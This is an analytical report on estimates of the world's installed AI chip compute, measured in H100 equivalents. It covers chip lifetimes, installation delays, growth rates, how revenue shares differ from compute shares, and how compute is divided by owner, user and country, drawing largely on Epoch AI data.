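Companies that own or sell the chips report that they last a long time. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still fully used, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Goedecke collects similar claims: Google has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization", and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. None of these statements includes the fraction of old chips that survive,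 and a server can stay in service after its owner replaces some of its GPUs.

Retirement dates are better evidence of how long chips stay in use. According to ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew its K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched them, and scheduled the V100's withdrawal for about seven and a half years after its launch. But Azure presumably bought many of these chips well after launch, so their average working life was shorter. A chip Azure retires may also remain in the world's stock, if someone buys it used and keeps running it.

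Write-off periods in company accounts don't establish how long chips stay in use either, because they reflect what a company expects, and a longer period also raises its reported profit. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which argues that GPUs stay useful for longer than their critics claim, reports that Amazon extended its write-off period for servers from three years to four in January 2020.

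The dispute over how long chips last hardly affects the world total at the end of 2025. If every chip had failed after exactly two years, the total would have lost only the 1.6 million H100e delivered before 2024, or 8% of about 20 million. The dispute matters more to chip owners, because a shorter life means paying for replacements sooner.

### Delivered but not switched on

Installation delays reduce the installed stock much more than ageing does. A seller such as Nvidia records revenue on delivery, but the customer may be a server maker that still has to build the chip into a machine and ship it to a data-centre operator, which then has to install it. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to "within weeks" by late that year.

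With a constant delay, the compute in operation today equals the total delivered by an earlier date. Epoch AI applied this to the roughly 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025:

| Delay between delivery and operation | In operation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e |
| Two quarters | 12 million H100e |

The faster sales grow, the larger the share of the stock that a given delay leaves idle. A one-quarter delay leaves 24% idle if the stock triples every year, but 8% if it grows 1.4× a year.

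Evidence on the delays is scarce. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. This implies that 74% of the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025 were running, with a 90% interval of 62% to 91%.

The delay also changes over time. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 racks reportedly waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated, so an unusually small share of delivered compute was running then. When such a backlog clears, operating compute grows faster than sales. A long bottleneck would eventually reduce sales too, since customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install.

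Using a single delay for every chip underestimates the installed stock, even if the delay is right on average. Suppose that a third of chips start work immediately, the rest wait a year, and total deliveries triple every year. If sellers have delivered 100 chips by now, they had delivered 33 a year ago. The chips that start immediately add 33 to the working stock, and two-thirds of the 33 delivered by last year add another 22, for a total of 55. Applying the average delay of eight months to every chip would give 48, and the typical chip's delay of a year would give 33.

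### Missing years and incomplete quarters

Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, around the end of 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. The missing years have little effect on today's total. The February 2025 analysis put Nvidia's installed compute at the end of 2021 at about 330,000 H100e, less than 2% of the 20 million delivered by the end of 2025.

Counting chips from before 2022 greatly lowers the estimate of early growth. In the January table, which leaves them out, the stock grew 5.6-fold during 2023, from 0.28 million to 1.57 million H100e. Adding the 330,000 H100e from before 2022 reduces this to 3.1-fold.

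Designers that enter the data late also make deliveries appear to grow faster. Epoch AI expects this effect to be minimal, because it estimates that they made less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own January table, AMD, Huawei and Amazon make up 25% of the compute delivered in the first quarter of 2024, or about 18% without Trainium2, which didn't arrive until late that year. The effect still seems modest, since a trend line through the table's complete quarters rises 3.9× a year with every designer included and 3.6× with only Nvidia and Google.

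Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming even sales causes a smaller, temporary error. Suppose Nvidia sells 50,000 units of a new chip in November, 100,000 in December and 150,000 in January. Spreading the 300,000 total evenly puts 200,000 in the old year instead of 150,000. The year-end stock estimate is then 50,000 chips too high, but the error disappears by the end of January.

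The latest quarter in a table can be very misleading when the data end on different dates for different companies. In the January table, Nvidia's figures stop on October 26, 2025, and Google's a week later, while Amazon's and Huawei's run to the end of December. A reader who missed the label "incomplete" would conclude that worldwide deliveries fell by 60% in the fourth quarter and that Amazon's share rose from 10% to 25%.

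### Growth rates and what they measure

Epoch AI has published three main growth rates for the world's AI compute or Nvidia's part of it:

| Published | Growth per year | Doubling time | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2.3× | 10 months | Nvidia's installed stock since 2019, at 16 bits, after failures |
| January 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months | Quarterly deliveries since 2022, at 8 bits, from five designers |
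| October 2026 | 2.5× | 9 months | Quarterly deliveries since 2024, at 8 bits |

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months. The 90% interval is 2.2× to 2.5× for the first growth rate and 2.7× to 4.1× for the second.

The January and October rates both measure deliveries, although the January headline said that "computing capacity" was doubling. They differ mainly because they cover different periods. Deliveries grew about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the H100, and Epoch AI's October rate leaves that year out. The January data already show the slower trend. Its complete quarters grew 3.9× a year from 2022 but only 2.7× from 2024. (Adding the incomplete last quarter reduces the 3.9× to 3.4×, close to the published rate.)

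Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the change wasn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause between chip generations, before Nvidia's first revenue from Rubin.

The February 2025 rate is lower mainly because it measures growth in the installed stock. The different starting year explains little of the gap, since Nvidia's stock in that analysis also grew about 2.3× a year between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. Newer data give almost the same result. The January table's Nvidia deliveries up to September 2024, plus the 330,000 H100e from before 2022, total 3.8 million H100e. The September cutoff allows for a three-month installation delay. By this estimate, the stock grew 11-fold in three years, or about 2.2× a year.

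The number format makes little difference to this comparison because an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e at both 16 and 8 bits. Leaving out other chip designers affects the level more than the growth rate.

The installed stock grows more slowly than deliveries when delivery growth speeds up, because the stock also includes older chips. It grows faster than deliveries after delivery growth slows, as in 2025, when the stock tripled while deliveries were 2.7 times those of 2024. If deliveries kept growing at a constant rate, the two growth rates would eventually converge.

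*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports a nine-month doubling time for the performance of the leading individual AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, not for the total installed stock. That performance depends on how many chips companies put in one system as well as on how many exist.

### The world total

Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100e on January 8, 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). By May, its estimate was about 20 million. The January total included Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025, while the May figure covered all of 2025, so the increase doesn't mean that the industry added 5 million in four months.

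Epoch AI's revisions to its TPU and Trainium2 estimates between those dates nearly cancelled out, adding about 0.8 million H100e and removing about 0.7 million.

The total has probably more than doubled since September 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that 8-bit compute had grown 2.6× in a year. If that year ended in September, the total grew from the 16 million H100e delivered by September 2025 to about 42 million. Extending the delivery trend gives a similar total. Sellers delivered about 11 million H100e in the year to September 2025, and 2.5 times that amount in the following year would bring the total to about 44 million. Both estimates include chips that weren't yet running.

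### A seller's share of deliveries and of the stock

A seller's share of the latest quarter can differ from its share of the stock, because the stock also reflects its past sales. The two are related like this:

new stock share = old stock share + (deliveries ÷ new stock) × (share of deliveries − old stock share)

In the January table, Google's TPUs made up 15.8% of the stock at the end of June 2025. In the third quarter, Google received 0.80 million of the 3.89 million H100e delivered, or 20.5%. Those deliveries made up 23.5% of the new stock of 16.54 million, so Google's stock share rose to:

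15.8% + 0.235 × (20.5% − 15.8%) = 16.9%

Both 20.5% and 16.9% are correct shares of compute for the same quarter. The first indicates where the market was heading, and the second is TPUs' share of the delivered compute. Using the later Trainium2 estimate raises each by less than one percentage point.

AMD, by contrast, had a larger share of the stock (6.4%) than of deliveries in the second quarter of 2025 (3.5%), when export controls blocked its chip for China.

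## Why a share of revenue is not a share of compute

A chip seller's share of revenue can differ from its share of compute by much more than its share of deliveries differs from its share of the stock. Two newspaper articles published on November 13, 2026 give different figures for Nvidia's share. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has about 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. According to *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia's customers pay about three times as much for an H100e of compute as Google pays for one from Broadcom.

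### Price per H100e

The price of compute from a given chip takes one division:

Price per H100e = average selling price ÷ conversion factor

The prices below are estimates from Epoch AI's sales table and its documentation. The TPU and Trainium2 prices are what the chips cost Google and Amazon.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
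| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 0.35 | $43,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $15,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $11,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
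| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

A dollar spent on TPU v6e chips buys 18 times as much 8-bit compute as a dollar spent on H20s. Some of the prices are uncertain, but the largest gaps would remain after any likely correction. A TPU v7 costs $6,300 per H100e at the top of its price range, while a B300 costs $15,000 per H100e at the bottom of its range.

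### From revenue shares to compute shares

Suppose buyers spend $10 billion on H100s and another $10 billion on TPU v7s. They get 400,000 H100s, which equal 400,000 H100e, and 833,000 TPUs, which equal 1.94 million H100e. Each chip accounts for half of the revenue, but the TPUs supply 83% of the compute (1.94 ÷ 2.34).

The same conversion works for any seller:

Compute share = revenue share × (average price per H100e in the whole market ÷ seller's price per H100e)

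In the example, the average price is $20 billion ÷ 2.34 million, or about $8,500. The H100's share of compute is therefore 50% × 8,500 ÷ 25,000 = 17%.

Epoch AI's table allows the same comparison for a real quarter, the third of 2025. The shares below assume that 325,000 Trainium2 chips were delivered that quarter, half of Epoch AI's revised estimate for the second half of the year.

| Designer | Share of spending | Share of compute | Share of units | Price per H100e |
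|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 79% | 64% | 42% | $17,000 |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 32% | $4,500 |
| Huawei | 7% | 4% | 8% | $28,000 |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 5% | $10,000 |
| Amazon | 3% | 6% | 13% | $5,900 |

Google and Huawei had equal shares of spending, but Google's chips supplied six times as much compute as Huawei's. Unit shares mislead in the other direction by making Nvidia look smaller than it is.

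A rough calculation for autumn 2026 gives a similar result. At $12,000 each, the 800,000 TPUs that Josh You estimates for the third quarter would cost $9.6 billion and provide 2 million H100e. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was $107.6 billion. If a fifth of that was for networking, as in the spring, and the rest was for chips at the B300's price of $17,000 per H100e, Nvidia supplied about 5.1 million H100e. TPUs would then make up 10% of the two companies' combined chip revenue but 28% of their compute. The prices are from 2025, so these percentages could be off by several points.

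### Margins and supply prices

Most of the price gap between Nvidia's chips and Google's comes from the seller's margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000, or $2,200 per H100e. Yet buyers pay almost three times as much per H100e for the B200 as for the TPU v7.

Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's margin was 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest rival's. At a margin of 75%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. At 55%, it sells for about $2,200. If two companies with these margins supplied equal amounts of compute at equal production cost, they would have 64% and 36% of their combined revenue.

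The industry's totals also show that production cost is a small part of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the components in the AI chips made by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2025 cost about $53 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue alone was $162 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

Custom chips look cheaper still because their recorded price is only what the designer pays its supplier. For a TPU, Epoch AI uses Google's payment to Broadcom, which leaves out Google's own design work and any profit Google could make by selling the chip. Anthropic reportedly pays about $25,000 per TPU v7, or $10,700 per H100e, though part of that is probably for racks and networking.

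The revenue recorded for a chip depends on who buys it. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least one million TPUs. A million TPU v7s supply 2.33 million H100e whoever owns them. They would add $12 billion to chip sales if Google bought them and rented them to Anthropic, but $25 billion if Anthropic bought them itself. As Google sells more TPUs to outsiders, TPUs' share of revenue could rise with no change in their share of compute.

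### Export limits and chip generations

The H20 costs the most per H100e of any chip in the table because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules but cut its price by much less. At Epoch AI's prices, H20s brought in about 13% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2024 but supplied only 4% of the compute Nvidia delivered. Huawei and Cambricon can also charge high prices per H100e because their Chinese customers cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

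The price of compute also falls from one chip generation to the next. One H100e cost $38,000 when bought as A100s, $25,000 as an H100 and $15,000 as B200s. Epoch AI found that the price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose sixfold between the P100 in 2016 and the H100 in 2022, while computation per dollar rose 17-fold. Narrower number formats account for part of that gain.

Revenue growth understates growth in compute. Nvidia's compute revenue rose by a factor of 1.6, from $102 billion in fiscal 2025 to $162 billion in fiscal 2026. Its deliveries rose by a factor of 2.7, from 3.3 million H100e in calendar 2024 to about 8.9 million in 2025, so its revenue per H100e fell from about $31,000 to $18,000. The 2025 deliveries combine three quarters from Epoch AI's January table with the 2.96 million H100e that Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives for the fourth quarter.

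The price per H100e doesn't fall with every new model. A B300 costs 16% more per H100e than a B200 because the two have the same 8-bit speed, and the buyer pays extra for the B300's larger memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

### Networks, memory and timing

Some of chip companies' revenue comes from products other than chips. Networking was about 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and 20% in the quarter to April 2026. Converting data-centre revenue into compute at a fixed rate would have overstated the growth in Nvidia's compute between those quarters by about 15%.

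Server parts also raise the price. SemiAnalysis' estimates for a rack of B200s come to $17,000 to $19,000 per H100e, compared with $15,000 in the table.

More expensive memory can raise revenue without adding any compute. Epoch AI describes HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. If its price doubled in 2026 from $15 to $30 per GB, a B300 would cost Nvidia about $4,300 more to make, and a TPU v7 would cost Broadcom about $3,000 more. If both companies passed on only the extra cost, the B300's price would rise by 10% and the TPU's by 25%. Broadcom would gain revenue share from Nvidia although neither had supplied any more compute. If Nvidia instead kept its margin at 75%, the B300's price would rise by $17,000, or 40%.

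Sellers also record revenue before the chips start running, and this delay matters most for a seller that is growing quickly. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If installation took one quarter, only the 1 million H100e shipped in the second quarter would have started running in the third.

Adding up revenue across the industry can count the same chip several times. A cloud company that buys an H100 for $25,000 and rents it out for $1.30 an hour earns about $11,000 a year from it if the chip is never idle. The chip adds to Nvidia's revenue when it is sold and to the cloud company's revenue every year after that. Double counting can also happen within one company's accounts. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud division mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold and then rents back. This has little effect on Nvidia's total, because software and cloud services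 make up only a few percent of its compute revenue.

Rental income is a larger problem in Amazon's figures. Amazon's chip business had more than $25 billion in annualised revenue by December 2026, but the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips delivered by the end of 2025 cost only $5.6 billion, at $4,000 each. The revenue includes both rent from cloud customers and income from Amazon's other processors, so it isn't comparable with Nvidia's chip sales.

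Chip counts can avoid the problem. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists each cluster under its operator and doesn't count the chips again for the tenants who use them.

### Nvidia's market share under different definitions

Published figures for Nvidia's market share often come without a definition of the market. Koh gives 80% without specifying whether this is a share of revenue or units. Cailian Press gives about 90% of the "AI accelerator" market, also without a definition. Air Street Press's figure of about 91% is Nvidia's share of mentions of AI chip use in research papers.

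The companies' accounts for 2024 show how much the definition matters:

| What counts as the market | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue and AMD's Instinct revenue | 95% |
| The same, plus Broadcom's custom chips | 89% |
| All data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD, plus all of Broadcom's AI chip revenue | 82% |
| Compute delivered by five designers, in H100e | 64% |

The first three rows use each company's own fiscal year, while the last uses the calendar year and the revised Trainium2 estimate. Nvidia's competitors together supplied more than a third of the world's new compute in 2024. Treating either of the first two figures as a share of compute would put their contribution at only 5% or 11%.

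In January 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of the world's total compute at over 60%, and it now puts the share at over 66% for the end of 2025. Nvidia's actual share probably didn't rise that much. In the January table, Nvidia has 64% of the stock at the end of September 2025, and the later cut to the Trainium2 estimate alone raises that to about 67%. According to Voronoi, Nvidia's share of deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 65.5%.

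The most recent figure is three-fifths, from Hindustan Times. A modest decline since 2025 would be consistent with the rapid growth in TPU shipments, but this figure is too rounded to show whether there was one.

### The case for revenue

Revenue is still the most reliable number available for most sellers. Auditors check it, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of number format. Estimates of Nvidia's compute start from its revenue and add assumptions about prices, which may be wrong. If Nvidia's actual prices in the third quarter of 2025 were 10% lower than Epoch AI assumed, its share of compute would have been 66% instead of 64%, with the same reported revenue.

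Prices can also reflect qualities that peak speed doesn't measure. The H200 counts as one H100e even though its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual margin. Weighting chips by price would therefore count an H200 as about 1.16 H100s. However, this premium is inferred from costs, and SemiAnalysis listed the same average price of $24,000 for both chips in 2024.

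Economists have a formal version of this idea for products whose quality keeps changing, such as computers. In a hedonic price model, they estimate how much buyers pay for each of a product's characteristics. For AI chips, a simple model would be:

ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(speed) + b₂ ln(memory capacity) + b₃ ln(memory bandwidth) + error

The economist fits the coefficients to the prices and specifications of many chips. If b₁ is 0.5, a chip with twice the speed and the same memory would sell for about 41% more (2^0.5 = 1.41). A chip's weight is its predicted price divided by the predicted price of an H100. If every chip sold for its predicted price, each seller's share of the weighted total would equal its share of revenue. Revenue share would then be a good measure of useful compute, and H100e would be a distorted one.

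An H20 costs 0.48 times as much as an H100 but has only 0.15 times its peak speed. When serving 100 users of a 70-billion-weight language model, it can do about 0.44 times the work of an H100, so price is a better conversion factor than peak speed for moderately busy inference.

Prices also seem to reflect memory when Nvidia sells two generations at once. In December 2025, IFP calculated that an H200 provided 70% as much 8-bit speed per dollar as a B300, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. It estimated that Blackwell chips were up to five times as cost-effective as H200s for the inference work that suits Blackwell best, but roughly equal for many other kinds.

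### Why prices are a weak guide to usefulness

The hedonic argument holds only if buyers can choose freely among all the chips. Such buyers would buy more of any chip that was cheap for what it could do, until its price rose or the prices of competing chips fell.

Google's TPUs don't meet this condition. Google pays $12,000 for a TPU v7, 72% less than the price of a B300. Other companies can't buy TPUs at that price, so they can't bid it up. Weighted by price, a TPU v7 would count as only 0.28 of a B300, which is hard to believe when it has about 8% less 8-bit speed, 7% less memory bandwidth and a third less memory. If prices matched usefulness, every chip would produce the same number of tokens per dollar, but the TPU v7 produced clearly more in the FP8 tests by Shan and colleagues.

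Nvidia's high margin also makes it hard to infer compute from revenue. Koh explains that a company that builds its products on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, ties its code to Nvidia's chips and finds it a hassle to switch, even to chips that may be cheaper or faster. Some of Nvidia's premium represents real value, because good software makes a chip more useful. Customers pay the rest to avoid rewriting their code, and the size of each part can't be determined from the price alone.

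Export limits divide the market, so a chip's price can change even if the chip stays the same. The Siyuan 590's average price in yuan rose 26% in 2025, the year the US blocked sales of the H20 to China. Weighting by price would count each Siyuan 590 sold in 2025 as 26% more compute than an identical one sold in 2024.

Even among Nvidia's chips, prices can be out of proportion to how useful the chips are for a particular kind of work. On Epoch AI's inference index, a GB300 equals about 25 H100s for long agentic tasks, but it costs $43,000, only 1.7 times as much as an H100. If H100s were priced in proportion to the index, they would sell for about $1,700. Their price stays higher partly because the GB300's advantage is smaller for other work, and partly because buyers can't get as many new chips as they want.

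Price weights are therefore most reliable for chips that the same buyers can choose between at the same time, such as the H200 and the B300 in the US in late 2025. They are a poor basis for comparing Nvidia's share with Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's.

### What revenue does measure

Revenue is the right measure for questions about money. Nvidia's share of chip spending indicates how much it can invest in new designs or in reserving factory capacity, and the growth in spending helps in judging how long buyers can sustain it. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

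Revenue can also show a change in demand before anyone has estimated the number of chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier. Demand for custom chips and the networks around them was clearly growing fast.

Some policy questions need both measures. When the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia lost a product that had brought in 13% of its chip revenue the year before. That percentage is a fair guide to the cost for Nvidia. For Chinese developers, the loss depended on what share of their planned work was running models rather than training them, because the H20 runs models much better than would be expected from its peak speed.

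## Shares by owner, user and country

Shares of AI compute can be calculated by the chips' designer, owner, user or location. For example, Amazon designed and owns the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic runs its models on them, and they count towards the compute in the United States.

| Question | This Trainium2 | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it? | Amazon | Sellers' and suppliers' accounts |
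| Who owns it? | Amazon | Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| Who uses it? | Anthropic | Power capacity, cloud spending |
| Where is it? | United States | Customs records, domestic production |

A chip's designer, owner and user can be three different companies. Nvidia designed the B200s at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns them, and OpenAI uses them.

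### Owners

For custom chips, Epoch AI simply assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales in four steps:

1. Set a total for the largest buyers. Nvidia said for most of 2025 that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.
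2. Split the total using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's whole revenue to Microsoft, which is roughly 21% of its data-centre revenue.
3. Compare the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, which is unlikely during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%.
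4. Allow for discounts. The largest buyers pay about 5% to 10% less than others, so they get more chips for the same money.

The correction for discounts is:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the large buyers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. With *h* at 50%, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06. Nvidia delivered about 2.5 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, so Microsoft received about 2.5 million × 21% × 1.04 = 550,000 H100e.

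The analysts' estimates are the least reliable input. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed how many it bought.

Epoch AI uses other evidence for some owners. It counts xAI's chips using its own research on the Colossus sites, and CoreWeave's using stock-market filings. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU, which fits the H100 and H200. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that capacity and Nvidia's sales mix. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

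| Owner at the end of 2025 | Compute | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million H100e | TPUs (3.7 million), Nvidia (1.2 million) |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | Nvidia |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Nvidia (1.8 million), AMD (0.5 million) |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.0–1.2 million | Huawei, Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Nvidia |
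| xAI | 0.55 million | Nvidia |

Google owns the most AI compute because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Google has about 25% of the world's total, while Chinese companies together have just over 5% (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that the five American "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. That is 14.2 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million, which leaves about 1 million for Oracle after subtracting the other four companies' shares. This fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that Oracle bought 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025.

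Roughly 3 million H100e belong to owners outside these groups. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, but most of this compute may belong to smaller cloud companies, including many that build data centres for governments' national AI projects.

Early estimates, posted online in December 2024, put Google at 1 million to 1.5 million H100e at the end of that year and Microsoft at 750,000 to 900,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Google had 1.36 million at that time. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on many of the same analysts and company statements.

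The assumption that Google owns every TPU will no longer hold for 2026, since Anthropic is buying some. Joint ownership also makes the table less precise, because Epoch AI assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI even though outside investors own part of it.

### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they hardly appear in a table of owners. Epoch AI estimates their use by starting from data-centre power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

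Epoch AI assumes that the power capacity OpenAI adds each year holds the same mix of Nvidia chips that Nvidia sold about a quarter earlier. It then divides that capacity by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Including its share of the other computing equipment, an H100 needs 1,453 watts and a B200 in a large rack needs 2,090 watts.

A simplified version of the calculation has three parts:

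| Period | Power added | Chips added | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | A100s and H100s | 0.10 million H100e |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 275,000 Hopper | 0.28 million |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 298,000 Hopper, 415,000 Blackwell | 1.35 million |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The last row assumes that Blackwell chips took two-thirds of the new power, which gives nearly the same overall mix of chips as Epoch AI's model. The total is about 1.7 million H100e, compared with the full model's median of 1.74 million and 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

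OpenAI's total depends on the product mix because Blackwell chips provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt and Hopper chips about 690. If Blackwell chips had used only half of the new power in 2025, the total would fall to 1.6 million H100e.

The estimate of OpenAI's compute depends more on what the company meant by 1.9 GW. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other losses, OpenAI may have had little more than 1 million H100e.

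OpenAI's cloud spending provides a partly independent check on the power model's estimate. Epoch AI converted the reported $16.3 billion for 2025 into compute at typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the power model. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed its capacity. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used about 52% of this power. Trainium2 chips provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs, so the average is about 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying this by 1,377 MW, the median of Epoch AI's range, gives 1.19 million H100e.

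Other evidence on Anthropic's compute is mixed. Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 alone at Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi, which supports a total above 1 million. But it reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo puts its power capacity at 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent, which could explain the difference.

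Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, requires a different method because it uses its parent company's chips. Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owns and estimates that 69% were running at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

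3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) = 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI says the two percentages involve "significant guesswork". Its estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI lab, depends on a similar guess, because Meta also uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for December 2025:

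| Developer | Compute used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers' share was 38%. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were running, but DeepMind and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, so the share would be about 47%. This supports Epoch AI's finding in May 2026 that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers and companies that run open models, recommendation systems or image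 generators.

The leading developers' share has probably risen since then. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the share of two companies with 20% of the world's compute rose by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years.

Epoch AI also counts compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's total includes the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own cloud customers, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's total leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

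### Countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares come from a data set called AI Chip Imports, which Epoch AI released in October 2026. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, since a Huawei chip that is made and used in China never crosses a border. The basic sum for any country is:

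Compute in the country = imports − exports + domestic production

Exports have to be subtracted from imports because chips pass through several countries. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data site OEC, lists Hong Kong as the largest importer of processor chips in 2023, ahead of mainland China, Singapore and South Korea, but Hong Kong re-exports most of these chips. The category also includes processors for phones and PCs, so a country's share of it is a poor measure of its AI compute.

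Trade with Mexico creates a similar problem in US import records, which count a GPU twice if it enters the United States, goes to Mexico for assembly and returns inside a server. Waugh finds in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that Mexico is important for both US imports and exports of AI-related products.

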